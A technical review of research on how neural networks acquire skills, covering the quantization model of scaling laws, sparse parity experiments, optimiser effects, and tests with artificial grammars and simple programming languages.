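With *a* = 1, the frequencies are proportional to 1/rank², and skill *i* has a probability of 0.608/*i*². If τ is 1,000, the network learns 24 skills from a million examples, and 2.5 percent of examples require a skill it hasn't learned. From ten million examples, it learns 77 skills, and the share falls to 0.8 percent. Ten times the data therefore multiplies the number of skills by about 3.2 and divides the excess loss by about the same factor. With *a* = 0.4, ten times the data multiplies the number of skills by 5.2 but divides the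 excess loss by only 1.9, because more of the loss comes from rare skills.

Michaud and colleagues apply similar reasoning to model size and training time. If every skill takes up the same number of weights, *n* is proportional to the size of the network, and the excess loss falls as size to the power −*a*. If learning time is inversely proportional to frequency, the exponent for training steps is the same as for data.

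### Five hundred parity puzzles

To test the model, they built multitask sparse parity, a bit puzzle with 500 subtasks. Each input has 500 control bits followed by 100 random task bits. Exactly one control bit is on, and it indicates the subtask. Each subtask has its own hidden set of three task bits, and the answer is 1 if an odd number of the three are 1. There are 161,700 possible sets, and knowing only one or two of the right bits doesn't help, because each missing bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

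The subtask frequencies followed the power law with *a* = 0.4, so the most common subtask made up about 35 percent of the examples and the rarest about one in 17,000. The networks were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) rather than transformers. MLPs have no attention and process the whole input at once, here through a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons.

On each subtask, the loss stayed flat and then dropped. The drops came roughly in order of frequency, most frequent first, and the average loss over all subtasks fell smoothly, close to a power law. Networks also needed a minimum amount of data or a minimum width to learn a given subtask, although the results for width were noisier.

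The experiment shows that the proposed mechanism can work. The researchers built in the separate subtasks and the power law, so only the sudden drops, the learning order and the exponents tested the theory. The predicted exponents were partly wrong. Learning time grew as frequency to the power −0.81 instead of −1, so a subtask ten times rarer took about 6.5 times as long to learn. The average loss fell as the number of steps to the power −0.45 instead of the predicted −0.29.

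The faster learning of rare subtasks explains only part of this gap, since putting 0.81 into the derivation gives an exponent of 0.35. Another likely cause is that the list of subtasks ends at 500, while the derivation assumes an infinite list. For a network that has learned 100 subtasks, those beyond number 500 would account for about half of the predicted excess loss. Without them, the loss is lower and falls more steeply.

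The results for fixed training sets also departed from the theory. Michaud and colleagues measured each network when its average test loss was lowest (early stopping). When *a* was small, this loss fell much faster with data than predicted. The number of subtasks learned grew roughly as *D*^(1/(*a*+1)), but only if they included subtasks learned after the stopping point. They attribute the mismatch to a lack of regularisation (measures that discourage memorising). But the predictions for loss and for the number of subtasks should both hold for the same network, and the second fits only networks whose average loss is already rising. The loss formula probably fails for those networks because it assigns every unlearned subtask a fixed loss, whereas a network that memorises its examples can become confidently wrong on new ones.

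One method for finding skills in real language models groups predictions that would change a model's weights in similar ways. When the method was tested on the parity task, the group sizes should have followed a power law with exponent 1.4, but it gave about 1.1. Its estimates of skill frequencies in natural text are therefore too rough to test the theory precisely.

### Deriving the sudden rise

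The quantization model assumes that skills appear suddenly and that the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) derives both from gradient descent.

Their model doesn't have to discover the hidden bits. For each subtask *k*, it has a ready-made function *g*(*k*) that gives the correct parity, as +1 or −1, when control bit *k* is on, and 0 otherwise. The output is the sum of *u*(*k*) × *v*(*k*) × *g*(*k*), and training only has to bring each product *R*(*k*) = *u*(*k*) × *v*(*k*) up to a target *S*. With learning rate η, gradient descent on the squared error gives

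d*R*/d*t* = 2η *p*(*k*) *R* (*S* − *R*)

and therefore

*R*/*S* = 1 / (1 + (*S*/*R*(0) − 1) e^(−2η*p*(*k*)*St*))

This is an S-shaped curve. Each of *u* and *v* grows at a rate that depends on the other, so progress is slow while both are small, accelerates as they grow, and levels off near the target. The two factors correspond to two layers of a network. With a single factor per skill, learning would not start slowly. Frequency only multiplies time in the solution, so a skill half as frequent follows the same curve at half the speed. The model therefore predicts data collapse with an exponent of exactly 1.

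The solution also shows when the model learns skills one at a time. If *a* = 0.6 and every *R* starts at a thousandth of its target, skill 1 reaches 95 percent of its target before skill 2, which is three times rarer, reaches 5 percent. But skill 3 is only 1.9 times rarer than skill 2, and the model starts learning it before finishing skill 2. Far down the list, neighbouring skills have almost the same frequency, so the model learns many of them at once. Smaller starting values postpone this overlap but don't prevent it.

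It is still an assumption that skills are learned suddenly as data or model size increases. *Position* (2025), a paper on simple layered models, summarises the basic model as learning a skill if and only if the training set contains an example of it and the model has the matching function. A model of size *N* is assumed to have the functions for the *N* most frequent skills.

Real networks have to discover these functions, so Nam and colleagues added one constant each for time, data and width. They fitted the constants to two-layer MLPs trained on a single subtask. These networks learned 22 times more slowly than the basic model and needed about 800 examples and four neurons. With the same constants, the model predicted fairly well when each of five subtasks would appear in other MLPs. The networks took longer than predicted to finish learning a skill, because several neurons learned it together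 and some learned slowly. Results for narrow networks varied a lot between runs, and some of these networks used their few neurons for rarer subtasks.

They also trained a transformer on five subtasks with *a* = 0.9, which makes the fifth 21 times rarer than the first. Over five runs, the time before the *k*th skill began to appear grew roughly as *k*^1.9, as predicted. This is good evidence that the frequency rule can hold for transformers, though it comes from only five subtasks.

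But the rule depends on the optimiser. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, trained an MLP with Adam on two parity puzzles, one ten times as frequent as the other. The network took only about twice as long to learn the rarer puzzle, and made rapid progress on it only after learning the frequent one. They call this the domino effect and explain it with a simpler optimiser that uses only the sign of each gradient. At first, the frequent skill has much larger gradients and determines nearly all the signs. Once the network has learned it, those gradients vanish, and the rare skill gets full-sized steps.

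In their simplified model of training, the time to learn the rare skill grew roughly as 1/*p* under plain gradient descent. Under the sign-only optimiser, the rare skill never took more than about twice as long as the frequent one, and Adam's results fell in between. Learning time therefore depended least on frequency under the sign-only optimiser, which also made skills appear most strictly one at a time. If every skill took equally long to learn once its turn came, the loss on the 500 puzzles would fall with an exponent of 0.40 instead of 0.29. Michaud and colleagues trained with Adam, which may be another reason for their steep curve.

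### When frequency is not the same as usefulness

The most frequent skills are also the most useful only if every skill lowers the loss by the same amount each time it is used. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) dropped this assumption. They trained small linear networks on a mixture of 32 regression tasks, in which the network predicts numbers from other numbers. Each task consists of many features of decreasing strength. They proved that a network with room for *N* features does best by keeping the *N* with the highest product of frequency and strength.

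In the main experiment, the strength of a task's *j*-th feature was proportional to 1/*j*². The third feature of a common task therefore matters as much as the first feature of a task nine times rarer. This predicts that as the network gets wider, it starts to learn rare tasks long before it has fully learned the common ones, and the measured losses matched this prediction. For tasks of this kind, the unit of learning is smaller than a whole task, so a researcher who treated each task as one skill would find that all of them were only partly learned.

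Huang and colleagues also found an effect of size that the quantization model lacks. They withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time and then supplied it in a concentrated batch, which kept its overall frequency constant. Narrow networks picked up some of the task from each batch and lost it again before the next, while wide networks retained it. In the quantization model, extra neurons only make room for more skills. (The same paper reports that only the larger of its language models learned rare, complex tasks inserted into natural text.)

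### Skills that build on one another

The 500 parity puzzles are independent of each other, whereas a skill such as long division requires multiplication and subtraction. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, call this independence one of the main limitations of the earlier task. In their compositional version, several control bits can be on at once, and the answer is the parity of all the hidden bits of the subtasks those control bits select. With four subtasks of four bits each, the composite task is a parity of 16 bits.

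They trained MLPs on the four single subtasks and the composite. Although all five tasks were equally frequent, the networks learned the single subtasks first, and 27 of the 40 networks went on to learn the composite. When the training data contained only the composite, none of the 40 networks learned it within two billion examples, even though they saw up to five times as many composite examples as the networks trained on the mixture.

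A plausible explanation is that the networks compute the four small parities in one layer and combine them in the next, so they never have to find 16 bits at once. Consistent with this, networks with two hidden layers learned the composite much faster than networks with one, and only 19 of the 40 networks with one hidden layer succeeded. The 2025 paper calls the task fairly contrived, and parity is an extreme case because its difficulty rises steeply with the number of bits.

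The same work examined whether the skills occupy separate parts of the network. The researchers trained networks on two families of subtasks, each with three single subtasks and their composite. They then pruned the neurons that mattered least for one composite and briefly retrained the networks on it to repair the damage. The pruned networks could often still partly do the other composite because the two families shared neurons, though the amount of sharing varied between seeds. Training with a penalty that pushes all the weights of a neuron towards zero together separated the families better. The researchers could then prune more neurons, and the unwanted composite did not recover. A skill can therefore appear suddenly, as a separate unit would, without occupying a separate part of the network.

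In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) try to combine a skill's frequency and its dependence on other skills in one formula. They argue that the time to learn a skill is proportional to its difficulty, given what the network already knows, divided by the share of examples that require it. For instance, a network that can already square numbers learns to raise them to the eighth power much more easily.

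Their test, hierarchical sparse parity, arranges puzzles in trees. Each puzzle has its own small parity. At the root of a tree, this parity is the answer. Every other puzzle combines its parity with its parent's answer by NAND, which gives 0 if both are 1 and 1 otherwise. The networks, again MLPs, see only the bits, a label for the puzzle and the correct answer.

Without any trees, the rank correlation between frequency and learning time across 64 two-bit parities was −0.80. It was −0.77 and −0.71 with two other seeds, and −0.71 and −0.63 with two new assignments of frequencies to puzzles. Frequency therefore strongly influenced the order in which puzzles were learned but did not fully determine it, even for puzzles that looked equally hard.

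With trees of two levels, the researchers varied how often children appeared relative to their parents. When children were 1.1 times as frequent, the network learned no child before its parent in 96 comparisons, although frequency alone would put the children first. The network learned 7 of 96 children before their parents when children were twice as frequent, and 73 when they were five times as frequent, so it did not strictly need to learn the parent first. A child puzzle here involves only a few bits, so a network that sees it often enough can learn it directly, which it could not do with the parity of 16 bits. It is also less clear that networks reuse the parent's answer, since they might learn children later just because children involve more bits.

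Dependence also changes the shape of the learning curve for a single puzzle. If the answer is the NAND of two random bits, a network's lowest possible loss is 0.81 bits if it knows neither, 0.5 if it knows one, and zero if it knows both. In one run, the loss on such a puzzle stayed near 0.5 from about step 750 until the network learned the other bit more than 10,000 steps later. A researcher who expected one jump per skill could easily have misread this plateau as a half-learned skill.

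Minniti and colleagues also measured scaling exponents in larger trees, with one run per setting. For network size, the fitted exponents were within 6 percent of the predictions, although some of the networks temporarily forgot puzzles late in training and the researchers had to use earlier checkpoints for them. For data, the fits over the whole selected range look reasonable, but the two halves of the range disagree:

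| *a* | Predicted exponent | Whole range | Earlier half | Later half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.167 | 0.183 | 0.188 | 0.107 |
| 0.25 | 0.200 | 0.253 | 0.284 | 0.153 |
| 0.34 | 0.253 | 0.288 | 0.434 | 0.116 |

These curves bend throughout, so the fitted exponent depends mostly on where the fit starts and ends. The rough agreement is therefore weak evidence for a power law.

The assumption of independent skills therefore holds only when skills are equally hard and none makes another easier. Otherwise, both the order of learning and the derived exponent can change. If skill *i* needs a number of examples proportional to *i*^δ instead of a fixed number, the exponent for data becomes *a*/(1 + *a* + δ). With *a* = 1 and δ = 1, ten times the data reduces excess loss by a factor of only about 2.2. If rare skills are easier because they build on common ones, δ is negative, and with δ = −0.5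 the factor is 4.6. Because the same frequencies can produce very different loss curves, inferring skill frequencies from a language model's curve requires an independent estimate of δ, which nobody has for natural text.

### What parity puzzles lack as languages

These puzzles are languages only in a loose sense. They have no grammar, and the order of the bits doesn't matter, so swapping two task bits throughout the data would not change the problem for an MLP. All the bits are random and independent, so there is no context to interpret. The network predicts a single answer rather than a sequence of tokens, and the input always determines that answer, so the lowest possible loss is zero.

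The most important difference between the solvable model and natural language is probably that each example in the model has a label for the skill it requires. Skills develop independently in the model because each function is zero unless its own control bit is on. The sentence about the councilmen has no label to show that it requires pronoun resolution. A reader has to work out which skills a sentence requires, usually several at once, and a network that can't do this yet may not benefit from seeing a skill often.

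Minniti and colleagues came somewhat closer to language by training a three-layer transformer to write numbers such as 346 in words. They recorded how much each training step helped each prediction, then tried to reproduce these records with a few skills that each prediction either uses or doesn't. In the three layers, these on-or-off skills explained between 45 and 53 percent of the variation, compared with 75 to 79 percent for the same number of components without this restriction. Even in a task with a short, known procedure, discrete skills seem only to approximate what the network learned.

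Researchers could test whether the frequency rule depends on the label. With two subtasks, they could replace the control bits with two ordinary bits whose parity determines which subtask applies, and make one subtask ten times as frequent as the other. The network would then have to learn how to tell the subtasks apart while learning them. If the network still took about ten times as long to learn the rarer subtask under plain gradient descent, the rule would not depend on the label.

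## Tests with artificial grammars

Artificial grammars supply much of what the parity puzzles lack as languages. Most researchers use a probabilistic context-free grammar, in which each rule for replacing a symbol has a fixed probability. A small one might have five rules:

| Rule | Probability |
|---|---|
| sentence → noun-phrase verb-phrase | 1 |
| noun-phrase → noun | 0.8 |
| noun-phrase → noun-phrase *and* noun-phrase | 0.2 |
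| verb-phrase → *is* adjective | 0.5 |
| verb-phrase → verb noun-phrase | 0.5 |

A computer generates a sentence by starting from "sentence", applying rules until only parts of speech and fixed words remain, and then replacing each part of speech with a word. The pattern *noun is adjective* has a probability of 1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and *noun and noun is adjective* has a probability of 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.064. The applied rules form a tree with "sentence" at the root and the words as its leaves. The network receives only the words, which don't always determine the tree. For example, in *noun and noun and noun*, either the first two nouns or the last two can form a phrase.

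The grammar is context-free because the probabilities of the rules for a symbol don't depend on the words around it, so it generates "telephone is hungry" as readily as "man is hungry". Natural text reflects facts about which things can be hungry, and a language model has to learn these as well as the grammar.

### A grammar with facts about entities

Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, added such facts to a grammar much like the one above. The grammar's rules generate patterns of parts of speech 4 to 75 tokens long. A program then fills the patterns with words from a vocabulary that includes 900 entities (the subjects and objects), 200 verbs and 18,000 properties that describe entities, such as "tall".

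A verb can take only certain subjects and objects, and a descriptive property can apply only to entities of its own class. There are ten classes, each with 90 entities and 1,800 properties. Lubana and colleagues linked each entity at random to 15 percent of its class's properties, or about 270. The other 85 percent of entity-property pairs within a class never occur in the training text, so they are held-out combinations. Two entities of the same class share about 40 properties on average, which gives the network some evidence that they belong to the same class.

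The researchers trained a two-layer transformer on three tasks. In free generation, which made up 80 percent of the training examples, the model writes any valid sentence. In unscrambling, it puts the shuffled words of a sentence back in order. In conditional generation, it writes a sentence containing given words. Each training step used 128 new examples, runs lasted up to 100,000 steps, and the results are averages over three random seeds.

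Lubana and colleagues also propose a stricter definition of emergence than a fast rise in performance. Performance on several tasks has to improve at once, and the improvement has to coincide with the network learning something general about the language, such as its grammar. This definition is easier to test because researchers have to say what the network has learned and measure it separately.

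### Three phases of learning

The network learned the grammar first, and within about 100 steps it was writing grammatical, though often senseless, sentences. At about 1,000 steps, the share of sentences with a valid combination of subject, verb and object rose from almost zero to nearly 100 percent. The loss dropped sharply at the same point, so the choice of metric can't explain the jump. Soon afterwards, the network suddenly improved at unscrambling and conditional generation, mainly on sentences that don't require knowledge of descriptive properties.

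Those properties took much longer. For roughly the first 10,000 steps, the share of valid ones stayed just above the 10 percent expected by chance with ten classes. It then rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, eventually reaching 30 to 35 percent.

When Lubana and colleagues varied the number of descriptive properties from 14,800 to 38,800, only the timing of the third phase changed. This is good evidence that the network learns the three regularities separately. The order in which it learns the last two is less informative, because a theory in which networks learn frequent things first would predict the same order. The grammar chooses verbs and descriptive properties about equally often, but there are 90 times as many properties, so each verb occurs about 90 times as often as each property.

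Lubana and colleagues make the central claim that in the third phase the network generalises to pairs it has never seen. They argue that memorisation alone could give a score of about 15 percent, and at most 20. To get these figures, they add the 10 percent expected from chance to the share of within-class pairs the network could have memorised. By step 10,000, the network has seen about 320,000 descriptive sentences. If it must see a pair four times to memorise it, it can have memorised at most 80,000 of the 1.62 million pairs, or about 5 percent. If seeing a pair twice is enough, it can have memorised at most about 10 percent.

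But the scores of 30 to 35 percent come later in training. By then the network could have memorised all 243,000 linked pairs, for which the same formula gives 25 percent, so the gap is smaller than it looks. Applying the formula to free generation is also a problem, because the network chooses what to write. A network that had memorised one valid property for each entity and always used it would score 100 percent. The trained network clearly doesn't do this, but a high score alone can't prove generalisation. A more direct test would use pairs that never occur in training, and compare the probabilities of pairs within a class with those of pairs that mix classes.

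Even real generalisation to the whole class would not minimise the loss. A network that has learned only the class spreads its probability over 1,800 properties, but each entity occurs with only 270 of them, so the excess loss is log(1,800/270), or 1.9 nats per property. A large enough network, trained for long enough, should therefore stop predicting the unseen pairs, because they never occur in this language.

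### Predicting the third phase from percolation

Lubana and colleagues use percolation theory to predict when the third phase begins. The theory describes how separate clusters in a random network join up as links are added. The researchers draw a graph with entities on one side and properties on the other, and link an entity to a property whenever the two appear together in the training text. If the text includes a tall man, a tall lawyer and a stoic lawyer, a chain of links connects "man" to "stoic", although that pair has never occurred. Once most of a class is connected, the model has enough information to treat it as one class. Nayak and Varshney's theory relies on similar chains between skills.

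The size of the clusters depends on whether connections multiply or die out. Suppose each possible edge is present with probability *p*, and write *E* for the number of entities and *K* for the number of properties. An entity has about *pK* properties, and each of those has about *pE* other entities. Going from an entity to its neighbours and on to their neighbours therefore leads to about *p*²*EK* new entities. If this number is below 1, the chain soon ends and all clusters stay small. If it is above 1, the chain keeps growing and a large cluster forms. The threshold is

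*p* = 1/√(*EK*)

and the expected number of edges at that point is *p* × *EK* = √(*EK*). With 900 entities and 18,000 properties, this is about 4,025 edges. At the threshold, each entity has about 4.5 properties and each property about 0.22 entities. Dividing the graph into ten classes doesn't change the total, because each class needs √(90 × 1,800), or about 402 edges.

While few pairs repeat, the number of edges grows in proportion to the number of training steps. So if *E* stays the same, the third phase should start after a number of steps proportional to √*K*. Lubana and colleagues used data collapse to find the power of *K* that best aligned the transitions.

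| What they measured | Exponent with 900 entities | Exponent with 1,800 entities |
|---|---|---|
| Valid properties in free generation | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of a correct property in free generation | 0.5 to 1, closer to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1, closer to 0.5 |
| Rank of a correct property when unscrambling | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy at unscrambling | 1.5 | 2 |
| Loss on the whole sentence when unscrambling | 2 | 2 |

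The main prediction holds for the measures closest to the theory, but not for unscrambling. Across the range that Lubana and colleagues tested, the number of properties grows by a factor of 2.6, so an exponent of 0.5 means a delay by a factor of 1.6, and an exponent of 1.5 means a delay by a factor of 4.2. A separate method, which fits two straight lines to each learning curve and takes the point where they meet, gave an exponent of 1.4 for unscrambling. They have no explanation for the unscrambling exponent or for its change when they doubled the number of entities, but they suggest that the network also has to learn how to use its knowledge of the classes in the task. That is plausible, but it means the theory can't yet predict when a task that depends on the classes will improve.

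### What an exponent of one half can show

The range is narrow for measuring an exponent. If the learning time at one end is off by 15 percent, the fitted exponent changes by about 0.15. Lubana and colleagues also allow themselves to rescale the vertical axis by a power of *K*, since none of their measures is exactly the cluster size in the theory, and this makes a collapse easier to obtain. Because they kept the number of entities fixed within each collapse, they tested only how the formula depends on the number of properties. Doubling the number of entities while keeping the number of properties the same should delay the third phase by a factor of 1.4, which they could check by comparing their two sets of runs.

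If every entity-property pair were a separate skill that required a fixed number of examples, the learning time would be proportional to *K*, because each pair becomes rarer as *K* grows. The results for valid properties rule out this simple account, because exponents of 0.5 and 1 are far enough apart to distinguish.

The timing is harder to reconcile with percolation. About a quarter of the sentences describe an entity's property, or 32 in each step, so the network has seen 4,025 pairs after about 126 steps. It is still learning the grammar then, and the third phase begins thousands of steps later. A pair may count as an edge only after the network has seen it several times. If it takes four times, as in the estimate of memorisation, a rough calculation puts the threshold at about 7,300 steps, much closer to the start of the third phase. But most of those steps are spent waiting for pairs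 to repeat, which takes almost proportionally longer when there are more pairs. This raises the predicted exponent to about 0.85, so this simple form of percolation can match the exponent or the timing but not both.

An exponent of one half also has other possible explanations. Lubana and colleagues mention community detection in the 2024 version. This is the problem of working out which group each member of a network belongs to from the links between members, and the number of links needed to solve it also grows as √(*EK*). So we can't tell from the exponent whether the model follows chains of pairs or sorts entities into classes by some other statistical method. The two are especially hard to separate in this language, because no descriptive sentence links an entity to a class other than its own.

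Another explanation involves only the optimiser. Lubana and colleagues used Adam, which divides each weight's average gradient by the gradient's typical size, so when gradients are noisy, a weight moves at a speed proportional to its gradient's signal-to-noise ratio. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta use this to derive learning times for a simple table of word pairs, and the same argument can be applied to the entities and properties. If there are *L* linked pairs, each occurs in 1/*L* of the descriptive sentences. Its average gradient is proportional to 1/*L* and the noise to 1/√*L*, so the ratio is proportional to 1/√*L* and the learning time grows as √*L*. Since *L* is proportional to *EK*, this gives the same square root without relying on clusters.

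Neither study makes this connection, and a table of pairs is much simpler than a transformer. But changing the optimiser or the number of classes could distinguish the two explanations. With plain gradient descent, the learning time for the table would be proportional to *L*, which gives an exponent of 1, while the percolation threshold doesn't depend on the optimiser. Going from ten classes to two, with the same share of linked pairs, makes *L* five times as large. On the optimiser explanation, this should delay learning by a factor of 2.2, while the percolation threshold stays at 4,025 edges. Lubana and colleagues trained networks with two classes as well as ten, so their existing runs may already be enough to test this.

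The version published in 2025 has the same experiments and exponents. Lubana and colleagues now require "discontinuous" instead of "nonlinear" improvement in their definition of emergence, and they add a longer reply to the claim that jumps come from the metric. The main text no longer mentions that the unscrambling exponent changes with the number of entities, and the passage on percolation now omits the remark about community detection. Someone who read only the published main text would probably think the case for percolation is stronger than it is. Both versions call the match qualitative, which seems right.

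### Whether networks learn simple parts first

The first two phases suggest that networks learn a language in stages. *Unraveling Syntax* examines whether these stages follow the structure of the grammar, with a network learning a simple part before the larger structure that contains it. The rules for noun phrases in the small grammar above form one such part, called a subgrammar. Since the excess loss splits into contributions from the subgrammars, researchers can plot a learning curve for each subgrammar.

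In small transformers, the losses on all the subgrammars fell together from the start. The paper contrasts this with children, who, it says, master simple structures first. It also shows that gradient descent must produce this pattern if no training step that improves one subgrammar makes another worse. Large networks trained on small grammars may meet this condition because they have spare capacity. The narrow networks of Huang and colleagues would violate it, because they kept losing a rare task while they trained on others.

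The paper's evidence against a fixed order is limited, because the subgrammars in its two main examples were about equally frequent. In one example, all three occurred in every sentence, and in the other they had probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The frequency-order theory, too, predicts that a network learns such parts at nearly the same time. A better test would make a simple part rare and a complicated one common, to see whether frequency or simplicity matters more.

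Recursion, where a rule for a symbol produces that same symbol again, makes the total excess loss grow quickly. The paper's example has a single symbol S, which becomes *x* with probability *p* and "(S and S)" otherwise. Each S produces 2(1 − *p*) new ones on average, so the average number of S symbols per sentence is 1/(2*p* − 1). This is 2 for *p* = 0.75 and 10 for *p* = 0.55. If the network makes the same small error on each S, its excess loss per sentence is five times as large at *p* = 0.55 as at *p* = 0.75. The measured losses rose roughly this way as *p* approached one half.

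A network trained on nested brackets had a very low average loss on ordinary strings. Its predictions stayed accurate when the researchers made the string longer without nesting the brackets more deeply, but got steadily worse as the nesting deepened, even though the correct next-token probabilities were the same in all the test strings. Deep nesting is rare in strings generated by the grammar, so these errors barely affect the average loss. The paper doesn't establish whether small transformers are unable to represent deep nesting or whether training just doesn't find the right weights.

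Two-layer transformers ended with a lower loss when they trained on one subgrammar before the full grammar, even though they spent less time on the full grammar. Four-layer transformers did not benefit. The early training also had a lasting effect on the networks' activations, which the researchers compared across 30 seeds using a similarity score between 0 and 1. After 20 passes over the subgrammar data and 45 over the full grammar, the average similarity of the attention layers was 0.30, compared with 0.25 for networks that had trained only on the full grammar. Starting with a subgrammar seems to lead different seeds towards more similar solutions, even where it doesn't lower the loss.

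*Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) tested a different kind of order, from general categories to specific ones. Every sentence in its language contains a word from each of four categories, M, N, P and Q, in that order. N, P and Q each have two subcategories, and a word from the first subcategory of P can only follow a word from the first subcategory of N. The subcategories of P and Q divide again in the same way. An extra word at the beginning or end keeps the network from relying on fixed positions.

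Wang and colleagues tracked how the network's representations of the P and Q words formed groups over 150,000 training steps. The words had separated into the two main categories by step 24,000, into subcategories by step 69,000, and into the finest divisions by step 134,000. The network therefore started with rules that were too general and restricted them later. These timings come from a single run. Wang and colleagues trained a hundred more models to check the order and conclude that it holds generally.

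The order may come partly from how much each level helps with prediction. Knowing that the next word belongs to Q excludes most of the vocabulary, while each later division only halves the remaining choices. The order can't come from how often the categories occur, since every sentence involves all three levels. Lubana and colleagues' network seems to learn in a similar order. It learned which part of speech comes next, then began to learn which class a property must belong to, and had not yet learned which 270 properties go with each entity.

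### When learning goes in stages

The grammars so far were designed by hand, and any of them might be unusual. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta instead drew their grammars at random and controlled how many rules each symbol uses. In their two-level trees, the root produces two hidden symbols and each of these produces two tokens, so every sequence has four tokens. All the symbols come from the same vocabulary of size *V*. Each symbol can in principle produce any of the *V*² ordered pairs of symbols, with random probabilities.

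A parameter β sets how unequal these probabilities are. In a dense grammar (β = 1.2), each symbol uses many pairs, and their effective number grows roughly as *V*^1.28 for large vocabularies. In a sparse grammar (β = 6), each symbol uses only a few pairs, however large the vocabulary is. The network must predict the fourth token.

On dense grammars, the network learned in two stages. It first learned how the fourth token depends on the third, which shares its parent in the tree. The loss then stayed flat at exactly the value calculated for a predictor that uses only the third token. With a vocabulary of 48, this plateau ended at about a thousand times the step count at which it began. After the plateau, the network began to use the first two tokens, which are related to the fourth only through the root. On sparse grammars there was no plateau, and the network learned to use all three tokens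 together.

The time needed also grew very differently with the size of the vocabulary:

| Grammar and stage | Fitted exponent of *V* | Effect of doubling *V*, using the nearest simple power |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, third token only | 1.00 ± 0.02 | 2 times as long |
| Dense, all three tokens | 3.04 ± 0.34 | 8 times as long |
| Sparse, single stage | 0.44 ± 0.03 | 1.4 times as long |

At β = 2, between the two regimes, the network still learned in two stages, with exponents of 0.73 and 2.06, though those runs used a smaller network. The transition from staged to simultaneous learning therefore seems gradual.

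The argument about Adam accounts for two of the three exponents. In a sparse grammar, a given first token of a pair appears in only one of every *V* examples, so the learning time grows as √*V*, apart from a logarithm, just as it grew as √*L* for the linked pairs. In a dense grammar, any one token gives little information about the next. This weakens the signal, but the weights also have less far to move, because the correct probabilities are already close to equal. The two effects cancel, and the remaining noise makes the learning time proportional to *V*.

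The derivation for sparse grammars assumes that each training step uses fewer examples than there are symbols in the vocabulary. The transformers used 128 examples per step with vocabularies of at most 48 symbols, so by the same argument their learning time should no longer grow as a power of *V*. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta acknowledge this and treat the argument only as a heuristic for the transformers. They confirmed both exponents in the table of pairs, using two examples per step. Nobody has derived the exponent of 3 for the second stage, the stage that matters most for a theory of how networks learn hidden structure. That exponent was also measured only with vocabularies of 12 to 48 symbols, because the network did not finish the second stage with 64.

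At β = 2, transformers with two attention layers reached the lowest possible loss, but those with one layer did not. On sparse grammars, the second layer made almost no difference. A researcher who tested only sparse grammars could easily conclude that small transformers don't need stages or depth to learn a hierarchy.

These results appear to conflict with the parallel learning in *Unraveling Syntax*. That paper notes that earlier evidence of stages came from grammars without recursion and networks that predicted only the last token. Both differences apply here too. But the findings may also be compatible, because one approach measures the loss separately for each part of the sentence and the other measures how much of the context the network uses. All the parts could go through the same stages at the same time, with the network predicting first from nearby tokens and later from the whole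 sentence. Researchers could check this by calculating the loss floors for short and long contexts separately in each subgrammar.

Theories based on random rules describe typical grammars, but some grammars behave differently. Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026), in *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics*, cite earlier work on grammars whose rules were chosen to remove the useful correlations between tokens. Those grammars were practically impossible to learn. It is an open question whether natural languages are typical in the relevant sense.

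### What the trained networks represent

A network could predict well from a long list of word patterns, without representing the tree at all. The usual alternative is something like the inside algorithm, a standard method for calculating the probability of a phrase from the probabilities of its parts. In the small grammar above, a single noun forms a noun phrase with probability 0.8. For *noun and noun*, the algorithm combines two of these to get 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.128. For three nouns, it adds the two possible ways of dividing the phrase:

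0.2 × (0.8 × 0.128 + 0.128 × 0.8) = 0.041

The inside calculation reuses the result for two nouns without listing whole trees, which saves a lot of work on long sentences. A matching outside calculation works inwards from the rest of the sentence. Together they give the probability that a particular stretch of words forms a particular kind of phrase.

Allen-Zhu and Li's study of GPT models trained on artificial grammars is the best-known evidence that transformers do something similar. According to Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, it is one of two studies showing that trained transformers approximately carry out the inside algorithm. *Unraveling Syntax* says the study shows how the networks encode the grammar's rules in their internal states. This is a much stronger claim than a low loss would support, since it concerns the hidden symbols that produced the text, and the networks never saw those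 symbols.

These studies examined networks after training, so they don't show how the networks learned such a method or how much data they needed. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* tracks learning during training. Its grammars produce trees of different shapes, so the network also has to work out which words belong to which hidden symbol, and different symbols can produce the same words. The loss again fell in stages, and the paper calculates the loss at each stage from the grammar. Each stage corresponds to the network representing another hidden symbol in the tree, which resolves some of the ambiguity and lets the network use a wider context.

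Probes showed a matching change inside the network. Early in training, it relied on pairs and triples of neighbouring tokens and used only its first few layers. Later, the most abstract information about the tree appeared in the middle layers, and the second half of the network gradually turned this information into a prediction of the next token. The calculated loss levels are separate evidence that the network uses this information, because a network that ignored the hidden symbol for a given stage could not get below the loss calculated for a predictor without that symbol.

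## Tests with simple programming languages

A program has an exact meaning, which is what it does when run, whereas the hidden symbols of an artificial grammar explain only how a sentence was generated. For example, a robot facing north on a grid that runs the program *turnRight, move, move, turnLeft* turns east, moves two squares and faces north again. Researchers know the robot's state after every instruction, even if the training text shows only the first and last states. They can also check a program that a network writes by running it, which is important because many different programs do the same job. The language's design also makes skills combine, because each instruction acts on the state the previous one produced.

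### A robot language and the question of meaning

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2024) tried to refute the hypothesis that a language model trained only to predict the next token does not model the meaning of the programs it reads and writes. Sceptics hold that such a model learns only surface statistics. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued this in 2020, but allowed that a learner could get meaning from programs paired with tests, though only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret the tests.

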